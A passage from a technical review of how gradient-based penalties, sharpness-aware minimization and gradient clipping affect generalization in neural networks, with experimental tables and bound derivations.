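The learning rate could affect the trace and the accuracy separately, so Jastrzębski and colleagues also changed the trace directly. They added a Fisher penalty to the training loss:

α‖average of g(xᵢ, ŷᵢ) over the batch‖²,

where α sets its strength. For any input, the gradient averages to zero over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. The products between different examples therefore vanish on average, and the expected value of the penalty is α tr F/b for a batch of b examples. To save time, they recomputed the gradient of the penalty only every ten steps.

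They first applied the penalty at learning rates 10 to 30 times below the best one, where networks reached nearly 100% training accuracy but generalized worse. Test accuracies in percent were:

| Network and data | Best learning rate | Small learning rate | Small rate with Fisher penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet | 54.67 | 52.57 | 56.73 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 45.86 | 36.86 | 49.87 |
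| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 76.94 | 71.32 | 79.66 |

In two further tests on CIFAR-100, a small learning rate with the penalty also beat the best learning rate without it (66.41% vs. 66.09%, and 57.05% vs. 53.96%). Ordinary gradient-norm penalties generally helped less.

The penalty also helped in four of five cases at the best learning rate with data augmentation. It raised accuracy from 54.70% to 60.00% for the Wide ResNet on TinyImageNet and from 59.82% to 65.08% for VGG-11. The other two gains were about 2 and 0.4 points, and a DenseNet lost 0.2 points.

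The penalty's effect depended on when it started. Jastrzębski and colleagues switched it on after 1, 2, 4 and up to 128 epochs. Starting late gave clearly worse accuracy and did not make up for the small learning rate, although a short delay seemed to help slightly. In a separate experiment, they trained one network with strong regularization and another with weak regularization for 20 epochs, then continued each eight times with weak regularization and different random seeds. The runs that began with a low Fisher trace were more likely to end in flat minima, so the early phase had a lasting effect on curvature.

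#### Why the penalty might work

Jastrzębski and colleagues propose that the penalty slows memorization. Early in training, the network's predictions are close to random, so a label drawn from them resembles a wrong label. Penalizing gradients on such labels should therefore slow learning on mislabeled examples more than on correctly labeled ones.

When 50% of the CIFAR-100 training labels were replaced with random ones, the penalty raised VGG-11's test accuracy from 30.05% to 51.33%, the largest gain in the study. With 25% replaced, accuracy rose from 41.74% to 60.18%. A ResNet gained about 5 points in both cases, but mixup, which trains on blends of two examples, did better on that network.

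Gradient norms supported the explanation. Gradients were larger on mislabeled examples than on correctly labeled ones, and a stronger penalty narrowed the difference. At the same training accuracy on correctly labeled examples, networks trained with the penalty had memorized fewer wrong labels. As the explanation predicts, the penalty worked about as well with uniformly random labels in place of the network's own predictions.

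All the experiments used images. The penalty also slowed learning on correct examples, which could cause underfitting at very small learning rates. The results concern only the Fisher trace early in training. Shoham and colleagues found that in fully trained networks, the trace is only weakly correlated with the gap.

### The gradient signal-to-noise ratio

The size of a gradient does not show whether the examples agree. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, measure agreement separately for every parameter. If mⱼ is the population gradient for parameter j and ρⱼ² is the variance of its per-example gradient, the gradient signal-to-noise ratio is

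rⱼ = mⱼ²/ρⱼ².

They relate it to the one-step generalization ratio, which is the expected fall in test loss after one small full-batch step divided by the expected fall in training loss. By the one-step calculation in the first section, updating parameter j lowers the training loss by η(mⱼ² + ρⱼ²/n) on average and the test loss by ηmⱼ². Let Wⱼ be the share of the fall in training loss that comes from parameter j. Then

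one-step generalization ratio = 1 − Σ Wⱼ/(nrⱼ + 1).

With many training examples, most of the improvement can carry over to new data even when the signal is weak. With 10,000 examples and rⱼ = 0.001 for every parameter, the ratio is 1 − 1/11, so about 91% carries over. With rⱼ = 0.0001, only half does.

Like the one-step calculation, the formula strictly holds only at the start of training. Liu and colleagues tested it on MNIST with ten training sets for each condition, varying the number of examples, the share of random labels and the network's width. The predicted and measured ratios nearly matched early in training. They later differed more but were still highly correlated after 2,500 epochs. On CIFAR-10, the ratios were correlated but did not match even at the start, a mismatch Liu and colleagues attribute to batch normalization.

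The ratio also distinguished real labels from random ones. In networks trained on CIFAR images, it rose early and stayed high with real labels but stayed low with random labels, although the training loss went to zero in both cases. For a typical parameter, the share of examples whose gradients had the same sign rose from about 50% to 56%. But Jiang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from random labels, because such labels change the data artificially.

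Liu and colleagues attribute the early rise to feature learning. They trained a two-layer network to predict the product of two inputs, and the ratio for the second layer rose. When they froze the first layer so it could not learn new features, the ratio fell and stayed low.

Later researchers have used the ratio to guide training. *Domain Generalization Guided by Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio of Parameters* (2023) notes that the earlier work gives no clear way to raise the ratio. The paper applies the ratio to domain generalization, where the test data come from a different kind of source than the training data. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses the one-step ratio for the same problem.

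### Rescaling changes the gradient but not the function

The main objection to gradient norm as a predictor is the one from the first section: two networks can compute the same function and have very different gradients. For the model f(x) = a·b·x with error e = abx − y and loss ½e², the squared gradient norm on an example is

e²x²(a² + b²).

As in the earlier example, it is 50 times as large at a = 10, b = 0.1 as at a = b = 1. The trace of the gradient-noise covariance grows by the same factor, because it equals (a² + b²) times the variance of ex. The generalization gap does not change.

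In a large network whose hidden units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number also leaves the function unchanged. This rescaling can change the gradient norm without changing the gap, so gradient norm alone cannot determine the gap. Jiang and colleagues merged batch normalization into the neighboring layers before computing their measures, because Dinh and co-authors had shown in 2017 that rescaling can easily change measures such as sharpness.

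The usual reply is that rescaling also changes the training path. One step with learning rate η changes the product ab by about −ηex(a² + b²), so the same example changes the function 50 times as much at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1). For x = 1, gradient descent near a minimum is stable at (1, 1) for learning rates below 1, but at (10, 0.1) only for rates below about 0.02. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so it can never move between these two settings. Among networks that start from similar weights and use the same learning rate, a large gradient therefore does mean that individual examples change the function a lot.

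This reply supports measuring gradients along the training path, as stability theory does, but the final gradient norm is still not a property of the learned function. A penalty could cut the squared norm at (10, 0.1) by a factor of 50 by making a and b equal, without changing any predictions. A smaller gradient norm or Fisher trace is therefore not evidence of better generalization until test results confirm it.

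Ratios avoid part of the problem, because rescaling multiplies the mean and standard deviation of a parameter's gradient by the same factor and so leaves its signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. In the example, the ratio for both a and b is the squared mean of ex divided by its variance, whatever the values of a and b, so the one-step generalization ratio doesn't change either. In a larger network, rescaling can still change the one-step generalization ratio, because it alters how much each parameter contributes to the fall in training loss.

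Another solution is to compare outputs instead of parameters. In *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training*, Johnson and Zhang (2023) train several networks in the same way and measure how much their predicted probabilities differ on unlabeled data. They prove a bound on the generalization gap that is proportional to √(DI/n) when I, the mutual information between the parameters and the training set, is not too large. D combines the disagreement between networks trained on the same data with the change in average predictions when the training set changes, and n is the number of training examples.

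On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, disagreement between networks trained on the same data predicted the gap almost as well as D. In several cases, reducing disagreement narrowed the gap while sharpness stayed relatively high. But D works only if little randomness remains at the end of training, which requires decreasing the learning rate or averaging the parameters over many steps. Johnson and Zhang found that with a constant learning rate and no averaging, higher rates increased disagreement even when the gap was the same, so D could rank networks only if they were trained at the same rate.

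## Why do gradient-norm penalties help, and when do they not?

SGD's finite steps already act as a weak penalty on gradients. An explicit gradient-norm penalty lets researchers set the strength of this effect separately from the learning rate. Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, minimize

L + λ‖g‖,

where L is the training loss, g is its gradient and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Other researchers penalize the squared norm instead.

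### One extra gradient per step

The gradient of ‖g‖ is Hg/‖g‖, the Hessian times the unit vector along g. For a network with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries. But the product is only the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along g, and two gradients are enough to estimate that. Zhao and colleagues move the parameters a small distance r uphill, to w + rg/‖g‖, compute the gradient g′ there, and use

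Hg/‖g‖ ≈ (g′ − g)/r.

Adding λ times this estimate to g gives

(1 − α)g + αg′, where α = λ/r.

The optimizer then takes its usual step from w, with this mixture in place of g.

Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, count the matrix multiplications each method needs per layer. An ordinary gradient takes about three, the finite-difference method takes six, and double backpropagation, which differentiates the squared norm exactly, takes nine. On ResNets, training with the finite-difference method ran more than twice as fast as with double backpropagation.

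### Sharpness-aware minimization

Foret and co-authors introduced sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) in 2021 to find parameters around which the loss stays low. It minimizes the highest loss within a distance ρ of w. For small ρ, moving by δ changes the loss by about g·δ. This is largest when δ points along g, so the highest nearby loss is about

L + ρ‖g‖,

which is the penalized loss with λ = ρ. In practice, SAM computes the gradient at w + ρg/‖g‖ and applies it at w. Zhao and colleagues point out that this is their own update with α = 1.

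SAM treats the uphill direction as fixed, although it changes with w. This omission matters only at order ρ², because slightly turning a step that already points along g does not change the loss to first order. For larger ρ, however, *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, 2024) notes that the penalized loss is a very poor approximation of SAM's objective.

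### Mean gradient or noise?

The effect of a penalty depends on which gradient it uses. By the identity for the squared norm, the average squared gradient norm over random groups of k training examples is about

‖ḡ‖² + tr Σ/k

when k is much smaller than n. A penalty on the full-batch norm acts only on ‖ḡ‖. A penalty on smaller groups also acts on the disagreement between examples, and it does so most strongly when k = 1. Zhao and colleagues compute both g and g′ on a mini-batch, so their method penalizes the mean gradient and the noise together.

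Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, tested whether the group size matters. They trained ResNet-18 with small batches of 128 examples and large batches of 5,120. They then divided each large batch into 40 micro-batches of 128 and penalized the average squared gradient norm of the micro-batches. For every method they tuned the learning rate and the penalty strength separately. Test accuracies in percent were:

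| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batches | 92.33 | 71.01 | 39.64 | 93.69 |
| Large batches | 90.00 | 66.45 | 27.71 | 90.37 |
| Large, gradient penalty | 91.98 | 70.22 | 37.78 | 92.77 |
| Large, Fisher penalty | 91.79 | 71.19 | 40.25 | 93.72 |
| Large, Jacobian penalty | 90.41 | 65.95 | 22.86 | 91.76 |

The gradient penalty recovered between 72% and 85% of the accuracy lost to large batches. Jastrzębski and colleagues' Fisher penalty, here also averaged over micro-batches, recovered all of it on three of the four data sets. The Jacobian penalty, which penalizes the sensitivity of the network's outputs to its parameters and weights every class and example equally, helped little or not at all. This suggests that weighting examples by their prediction errors, as the other two penalties do, is an important part of the effect.

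With micro-batches of 2,560, the gradient penalty reached only 64.23% on CIFAR-100, less than large-batch training without a penalty. Increasing the micro-batch size to 2,560 makes the noise term 20 times weaker relative to ‖ḡ‖². A larger coefficient could restore the noise term, but it would also penalize the mean gradient 20 times as strongly. Even with large micro-batches, the gradient penalty still gained about 4 points on TinyImageNet and the Fisher penalty 10. VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 reached 73.90% without a penalty, 76.89% with micro-batches of 100, and 75.11% with micro-batches of 2,500.

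In these experiments, a low gradient norm did not by itself indicate good generalization. In the runs that generalized poorly, the micro-batch norm rose sharply early in training and then fell far below its level in small-batch SGD. Large-batch training could also do well without reproducing the gradient norms of small-batch SGD. When Novack and colleagues rescaled each large-batch gradient to the length of a micro-batch gradient, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 89.99% to 92.16%, close to that of small-batch SGD, although the gradient norms followed a different course. On CIFAR-100, the same method reached only 68.4%, compared with 71.21% for small batches.

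#### The group size in SAM

SAM offers a second test, because the examples that determine the uphill step need not be the whole batch. Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, analyze a simplified SAM that moves uphill by ρĝ, without dividing by the norm. If a group of k examples supplies both the uphill step and the gradient at its end, that gradient is approximately

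ĝ + ρĤĝ,

where Ĥ is the Hessian of the group's own loss. Since Ĥĝ is half the gradient of ‖ĝ‖², the average step descends on

L + (ρ/2)(‖ḡ‖² + tr Σ/k).

If the uphill step instead follows the full-batch gradient, the extra term is ρĤḡ, which averages to ρHḡ, so only the penalty on ‖ḡ‖² remains. Standard SAM's penalty does not split exactly in this way, but Luo and colleagues show that the norm it penalizes lies between ‖ḡ‖ and √(‖ḡ‖² + tr Σ/k).

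They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with batches of 128 and varied only the group that determines the uphill step:

| Examples per uphill step | SAM, test accuracy (%) | Simplified SAM, test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 78.15 | 78.63 |
| 128 | 78.90 | 78.94 |
| 64 | 79.35 | 79.16 |
| 32 | 80.02 | 80.02 |
| 16 | 80.47 | 80.46 |
| 8 | 80.72 | 80.66 |

Plain SGD reached 78.91% with twice as many epochs, so the full-batch version of SAM brought no benefit. Small groups brought gains but slowed training. An epoch took 175 seconds with groups of 8 and 14 seconds with groups of 128, because the method processes the groups one after another.

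At a fixed ρ, smaller groups also make the whole penalty stronger, so this table alone does not isolate the effect of the noise term. Novack and colleagues retuned the penalty strength for each group size, so their comparison isolates it better.

Luo and colleagues also tried to strengthen the noise penalty without small groups, by giving examples with large gradients more weight in the uphill step. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy was 76.67% with SGD, 77.16% with SAM and 77.37% with the weighted version. When they randomized 20% to 60% of the labels in CIFAR-10, SAM beat SGD by 2 to 3 points. When they randomized 80% of the labels, accuracy was 46.5% with SGD, 37.7% with SAM and 53.2% with the weighted version.

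### Results on image classification

Zhao and colleagues' 2022 experiments cover more networks. They first tuned ordinary training, then tuned the uphill distance r for SAM, and finally tried values of α below 1 at the same r. Each result averages three or five runs. Some of the test errors, in percent, were:

| Network and data | No penalty | SAM (α = 1) | Penalty (α < 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.53 | 2.78 | 2.52 |
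| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 18.99 | 16.53 | 16.02 |
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 14.55 | 13.91 | 13.66 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.64 | 23.16 | 22.87 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 21.97 | 21.02 | 20.53 |

The penalty's advantage over SAM is small, and the penalty had one more tuned setting. Each penalized step also takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one. Luo and colleagues accounted for this by training SGD for twice as many epochs. On CIFAR-100, SAM then did no better than SGD with ResNet-18, but it was still 0.8 points better with ResNet-50 and 1.7 points better with a Wide ResNet.

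The best values of α were usually 0.7 or 0.8. When Zhao and colleagues raised α above 1, the gradient norm eventually collapsed to nearly zero, and the test error rose as soon as the collapse began. The final errors differed between runs even though all the norms were close to zero.

The earlier model with loss ½(pq − 1)² shows how this can happen. At p = q = 0 the gradient is zero, but the model predicts zero for every input. Without a penalty this point is a saddle, and training can leave it by increasing p and q together. Close to it, at p = q = s, the loss falls by about s², while the gradient norm rises by about 1.4s. So for any positive λ, the penalized loss is higher at small enough s than at zero. The penalty turns this useless solution into a local minimum, and a larger λ widens the region from which training converges to it.

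### Matching SGD with full batches

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, used a penalty to replace SGD's noise altogether. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every batch and changed the training method in stages:

| Training | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
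| Full batch, SGD's settings | 300 | 75.42 |
| Longer training, new learning rates | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| With gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| With penalty on blocks of 128 | 3,000 | 94.70 |
| With doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54 |
| With blocks of 32 instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68 |

Longer training and clipping recovered most of the lost accuracy. With these changes, full-batch training reached about the same training loss as SGD, so the remaining 1.9-point accuracy gap reflected worse generalization. Adding the penalty and doubling the learning rate together closed this gap. Doubling the learning rate without the penalty lowered accuracy slightly, to 93.75%.

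Geiping and colleagues divided the training set into fixed blocks and penalized the average squared gradient norm of the blocks, rather than the norm of the full-batch gradient, with a quarter of the learning rate as the coefficient. Smith and colleagues had derived this penalty for shuffled SGD. It acts on tr Σ even though the full-batch updates contain no sampling noise. Adding it to SGD raised accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, less than the variation between runs, which fits the view that SGD already contains such a penalty.

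Random image crops and flips still added noise, so Geiping and colleagues also generated ten altered copies of the data set in advance and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same copies. Without altered images, full-batch training reached 89.17% and SGD reached 90.07%.

Random updates are therefore unnecessary for good generalization on this task. The same recipe matched or beat SGD on ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, and came within about half a point on VGG-16. All these tests used CIFAR-10. Novack and colleagues warn that CIFAR-10 results often fail to carry over to CIFAR-100, as happened with their own step-length experiment.

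### Less noise, flatter minima or a better approximation?

Zhao and colleagues argue that the penalty favors flat regions because a small gradient limits how fast the loss can change nearby. But the full-batch gradient is zero at every minimum, however sharp, so a penalty on its norm can favor flat regions only before training reaches a minimum.

The noise term can still distinguish between minima. Luo and colleagues argue that the gradient noise covariance Σ is close to the Hessian near a minimum, so a penalty on tr Σ also flattens the loss. If so, explaining the penalty's benefit by lower noise is nearly the same as explaining it by flatter minima. But the approximation is rough. Zhang and colleagues found that noise and curvature are not proportional in trained networks. Also, when a model fits every example exactly, tr Σ is zero regardless of the curvature.

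An experiment by Dauphin and colleagues separates the two better. For half squared error and a network with one output f, the Hessian on one example is

∇f∇fᵀ + (f − y)∇²f.

The Hessian of the loss is the sum of two parts. The first, the Gauss–Newton matrix, is the curvature the loss would have if the network were linear in its parameters. The second is the network's own curvature times its error. Dauphin and colleagues penalized the trace of the whole Hessian in some runs and only the Gauss–Newton trace in others. They also trained with random noise added to the weights, which favors parameters where such noise raises the loss only a little.

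Weight noise and the full Hessian penalty target flatness directly but improved accuracy only slightly, while the Gauss–Newton penalty raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. The Gauss–Newton trace equals the Fisher trace, which is an expected squared gradient norm, so the Gauss–Newton penalty also penalizes gradient size. These results are evidence that flatness, measured by the Hessian trace, is not the whole explanation. They don't show whether the benefit comes from smaller gradients or from lower Gauss–Newton curvature, because the two measures are equal here.

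#### The bias of the finite difference

Karakida and colleagues found a third possible cause in the way researchers compute the penalty. With a squared norm and an uphill step εg, the finite difference equals

(average of H along the uphill step) · g,

while the exact derivative uses H only at the starting point. They trained a four-layer network and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 over a grid of penalty strengths and step sizes. A fairly long uphill step, with ε around 0.1, gave higher test accuracy than either the exact derivative or a finite difference taken downhill. If the norm at w were all that mattered, a less accurate derivative should not have done better.

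They explain this result for diagonal linear networks, in which each effective weight is a difference of two squared parameters. When many solutions fit the training data, the scale of the initial parameters determines which one training finds. A large scale leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squares, and a small scale to the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which uses fewer inputs. For the single equation 2β₁ + β₂ = 2, these solutions are (0.8, 0.4) and (1, 0), respectively.

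Karakida and colleagues prove that a weak penalty of strength γ acts like a reduction of the initial scale by the factor

exp(−γ(c₀ + εc₁ + ε²c₂)),

where c₀ and c₁ are not negative. A short uphill step therefore strengthens the preference for few inputs, and a downhill step weakens it. In simulations with 100 inputs, 50 examples and a target that used only a few inputs, longer uphill steps lowered the test loss until training became unstable. The preference helped because it suited the target. For a linear model with squared error the Hessian is constant, and all the ways of computing the penalty agree.

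The same analysis explains flooding, a method that reverses the gradient step whenever the training loss falls below a chosen level. An uphill step followed by a downhill step changes the parameters by −η(g′ − g), where η is the learning rate and g and g′ are the loss gradients at the first and second steps. The two gradients largely cancel, leaving exactly a finite-difference step on the gradient penalty.

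#### What the bounds predict

The trajectory term in Neu and colleagues' bound contains the gradient dispersion but not the squared mean gradient. Penalizing the gradient norm on small groups of examples should therefore tighten the bound, while penalizing the full-batch norm need not. The effect of group size in experiments by Novack and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues fits this prediction, and Luo and colleagues cite the bound as one reason for SAM's success. In their measurements, SAM reduced the trace of the gradient covariance at the end of training from 572 to 198.

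Flatness would explain much of the same evidence if tr Σ follows the Hessian trace. It also explains equally well the lower test errors in Zhao and colleagues' 2022 experiments and the flatter loss around Geiping and colleagues' penalized solutions. The failure of full-batch SAM counts against the version of the flatness account in which lowering the highest nearby training loss improves generalization, because full-batch SAM is the SAM variant that comes closest to minimizing that loss.

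Geiping and colleagues' result fits Nikolakakis and colleagues' stability bound for full-batch descent better than the bound based on dispersion. The stability bound contains the squared norms of per-example gradients, and a penalty on small blocks reduces their average. Without sampling noise, the dispersion is only the squared distance between the full-batch and population gradients, which nobody measured in these runs. Neither bound explains why an inexact derivative of the penalty should work better than the exact one. The accuracies also do not test the bounds directly, because they depend on the training loss as well as the generalization gap, and the bounds cover only the gap.

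### Failures with some activation functions

Dauphin and colleagues found that an exactly computed penalty can help or harm the same architecture depending on its activation function, the nonlinear function each unit applies to its input. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, while GELU is a smooth curve of similar shape. Without a penalty, ResNet-50 reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet with either function. Increasing the penalty coefficient raised accuracy with GELU, up to a coefficient of 0.1, but lowered it with ReLU. A Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern.

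The derivative of the penalty contains the Hessian, and much of the network's own curvature depends on the second derivative of the activation function. Software sets that second derivative to zero everywhere for ReLU, so the computed derivative of the penalty contains no information about what would happen if a unit switched on or off.

To test this explanation, Dauphin and colleagues changed only the second derivative that the software uses for each activation function. ReLU with an artificial, smooth second derivative performed almost as well as GELU, and GELU with its second derivative set to zero performed as poorly as ReLU. These changes don't affect the network's outputs or ordinary gradients, so the experiment is strong evidence that the missing curvature caused the failure. SAM worked with both functions. Its uphill step can carry units across the point where they switch on or off,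 so the gradient computed after that step includes the effect of switching.

This may also partly explain why Karakida and colleagues' long uphill steps beat the exact derivative. But exact penalties do not always fail with ReLU. Novack and colleagues differentiated their penalty exactly, and it helped ResNet-18, which normally uses ReLU. They penalized the squared gradient norm of micro-batches and started from large-batch training that generalized poorly, so there was more to gain.

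### Failures with Adam and warm-up

Penalties can also interfere with the optimizer. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. Because this estimate is unreliable at first, training often begins with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2024), in *When Will Gradient Regularization Be Harmful?*, trained vision transformers of three sizes with and without warm-up, five times each. The test errors on CIFAR-10 with Adam, in percent, were:

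| Network | No warm-up | No warm-up, penalty | Warm-up | Warm-up, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti (smallest) | 15.94 | 14.37 | 14.82 | 13.92 |
| ViT-S | 15.43 | 14.41 | 12.07 | 12.40 |
| ViT-B (largest) | 18.72 | 16.11 | 10.83 | 12.36 |

Without warm-up, the penalty helped every network. With warm-up, it raised the largest network's error by 1.5 points. That was the only clear harm, since the increase for ViT-S was within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100 with warm-up, the penalty changed the error by about half a point at most. With RMSProp, a related optimizer, it lowered the error in five of six comparisons with warm-up and made no difference in the sixth.

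Zhao and colleagues attribute the harm to Adam's running estimate. The penalty makes gradients shrink faster early in training, and they calculate that this makes the adaptive learning rate more variable. By their formula, if the variance of the gradients shrinks by about 10% per step, the variance of the learning rate after 100 steps is about 48 times what it would be with gradients of constant size. Most of this increase comes from smaller gradients making the adaptive learning rate larger. Relative to the square of that rate, the variance grows only about fivefold. The calculation also treats successive gradients as independent, so it supports the proposed cause but doesn't establish it.

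Their remedy is to weaken the penalty during warm-up or omit it until warm-up ends. These changes improved CIFAR-10 accuracy by up to 3 points over applying the full penalty from the start, and omitting it until warm-up ends worked best. In Jastrzębski and colleagues' experiments with the Fisher penalty, however, starting the penalty late clearly reduced accuracy.

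## Does gradient clipping improve generalization?

Gradient clipping is simpler than a penalty and needs no extra gradient. With a threshold τ, it replaces a gradient g with

g · min(1, τ/‖g‖).

Ordinary training clips the mini-batch gradient, after averaging. Methods that protect the privacy of the training data clip every per-example gradient before averaging.

### Norm and noise

Clipping the four per-example gradients from the earlier example, (3, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), at norm 1 gives (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The trace of the noise covariance falls from 3.5 to 0.75, but the squared norm of the mean gradient also falls, from 1 to 0.25, so the ratio of noise to signal falls only from 3.5 to 3. Halving the learning rate instead would have had nearly the same effect on the update, reducing the noise term to 0.875 and the signal term to 0.25.

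With batches of two, the two forms of clipping differ:

| Clipping at norm 1 | Squared mean | Noise variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Mini-batch gradient | 0.35 | 0.48 | 1.37 |
| Per-example gradients | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

Clipping the mini-batch gradient increases the relative noise here. It shortens the batch gradient most when the two examples' gradients point in the same direction, as (3, 0) and (1, 0) do, and has no effect when they cancel.

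Clipping the full-batch gradient only shortens the step, like a temporary cut in the learning rate. Clipping improved accuracy in Geiping and colleagues' full-batch training, but it cannot have done so by removing sampling noise, because full-batch gradients have none.

### Bias

With random batches, clipping can also change where training settles. Suppose the model is a single number w with loss ½(w − z)², where z is 10 for one example in ten and 0 for the rest. The average loss is lowest at the mean of z, w = 1. With a batch size of 1 and a clipping threshold of 1, each example with z = 10 pulls w up with a gradient clipped to size 1, while each of the others pulls it down with a gradient of size w. The others are nine times as common, so the pulls balance on average at w = 1/9.

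If the tens are errors and every new example is 0, the shift reduces the loss on new data from 0.5 to 0.006. If the tens are genuine, clipping makes the model worse even though it narrows the generalization gap. With 100 training examples, the expected gap falls from 0.09 to about 0.011, because a rare example has less influence on w, but the expected population loss rises from about 4.5 to 4.9.

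Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, prove that no choice of learning rate removes this bias in general. Let σ² be an upper bound on the variance of the per-example gradients. On some problems, clipped SGD with batches of one can settle only where the average gradient has a norm of order min(σ, σ²/τ). They prove that clipped SGD can always reach a gradient norm of this order, given a small enough learning rate and enough steps. Raising the threshold τ reduces the bias, and in the example the bias disappears at τ = 9, when clipping no longer affects any gradient at the minimum.

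Models that can fit every example may avoid the bias. *Avoiding Bias in Clipped SGD for Overparameterized Models under Generalized Smoothness* (2026) proves that, for convex losses, clipped SGD reaches the minimum if the mean squared per-example gradient norm never exceeds ρ times the squared full-gradient norm and each batch holds at least 36(ρ − 1) examples. By the identity for the squared norm, ρ − 1 is the largest ratio of noise to signal that the first condition allows. For a ratio of 3.5, as in the four-gradient example, the theorem would require batches of at least 126 examples.

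The bias matters most for rare classes. Koloskova and colleagues cite 2019 work by Bagdasaryan and co-authors in which underrepresented classes had larger gradients. Per-example clipping therefore reduces the influence of these classes more than that of common ones.

### Bounds for clipped SGD

Hardt and colleagues' stability bound for convex losses is (2L²/n) Σ ηₜ. One factor of L limits how far apart the two training runs move, and the other converts that distance into a difference in loss. Clipping can replace only the first L with τ, because it doesn't change how steep the loss is. In the earlier example with L = 79, a threshold of 1 would at best reduce the bound for one pass from 125 to about 1.6, which is still too large to be useful for a loss between 0 and 1.

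The proof for convex losses also requires that two runs never move apart when they draw the same example. Clipping can violate this requirement because a clipped gradient need not be the gradient of any convex loss. For example, with the loss ½(x² + 0.01y²) and a threshold of 1, a clipped step moves the points (1, 100) and (1.42, 101) farther apart. For minimax problems, in which one set of parameters minimizes a loss while another maximizes it, *Generalization Analysis of Biased Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems* (2026) finds that the stability bound has the same order with clipping as without it.

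#### Information-theoretic bounds

A vector no longer than τ has a variance of at most τ². For clipped SGD, the dispersion V in Wang and Mao's 2022 bound is therefore at most τ², whatever the original gradients look like. Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning*, use this idea to state the bound

|gap| ≤ |flatness term| + √((R²d/n) Σ log(1 + τ²ηₜ²/σₜ²)),

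where σₜ is the size of noise that exists only in the proof. Besides clipping, the bound requires a loss with light tails and final parameters around which the loss is flat.

Earlier proofs add noise to the parameters for the analysis and let it accumulate over the steps. Xiong and colleagues instead add fresh noise to each set of parameters without carrying it forward, which keeps the flatness term small. But the effect of the data can still accumulate, and the printed bound does not account for this. For example, suppose z is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the loss is −100z · sin(w/100), whose gradient norm never exceeds 1. After 10,000 full-batch steps on 100 examples, starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.001, the generalization gap is about 0.1, which exceeds the printed bound of about 0.05 for τ = 1 and σ = 100.

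Noise does accumulate in Wang and Mao's bound, which remains valid when the dispersion V is replaced by the squared clipping threshold, τ². In the earlier example with a million parameters, a threshold of 1 gives the same trajectory term as before, about 2.2. Clipping guarantees that the dispersion is no larger than the value used in that example, but the bound is still above 1. Lowering the threshold or the learning rate would reduce it.

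#### Heavy-tailed gradients

Other theory allows gradients to have infinite variance. Li and Liu (2023), in *High Probability Analysis for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization with Clipping*, assume that the average of ‖g‖^α is bounded for some 1 < α ≤ 2. They show that, with high probability, the average squared norm of the population gradient during training is at most of order √(d/n). The result also requires a smooth loss, a clipping threshold that increases with the planned number of steps, and about (n/d)^((3α−2)/(4α−4)) steps. With d = 50 parameters and n = 50,000 examples, that is about 1,000 steps for α = 2 and 5,600 for α = 1.5, ignoring constants. The bound is of little use for networks with more parameters than examples.

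*Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* removes the dependence on the number of parameters and bounds the distance between the full-batch and population gradients by order ε + n^(−(α−1)/α), where ε is again the stability of the gradients. For 50,000 examples, the second term is about 0.004 when α = 2 and 0.027 when α = 1.5. The second term is the same for every algorithm, so clipping can help only by reducing ε or by making training converge.

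Neither result bounds the generalization gap, since a small population gradient does not mean that the training and population losses are close.

### Clipping with added noise

Differential privacy directly bounds the generalization gap. A training algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if replacing one training example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from an additional probability δ. Private SGD clips each example's gradient to norm at most τ, averages the clipped gradients over a batch of b examples, and adds Gaussian noise. Replacing an example changes the clipped average by at most 2τ/b, and the noise hides that change. Clipping the mini-batch gradient instead would not limit one example's influence in this way, because a single large gradient could determine the direction of the step.

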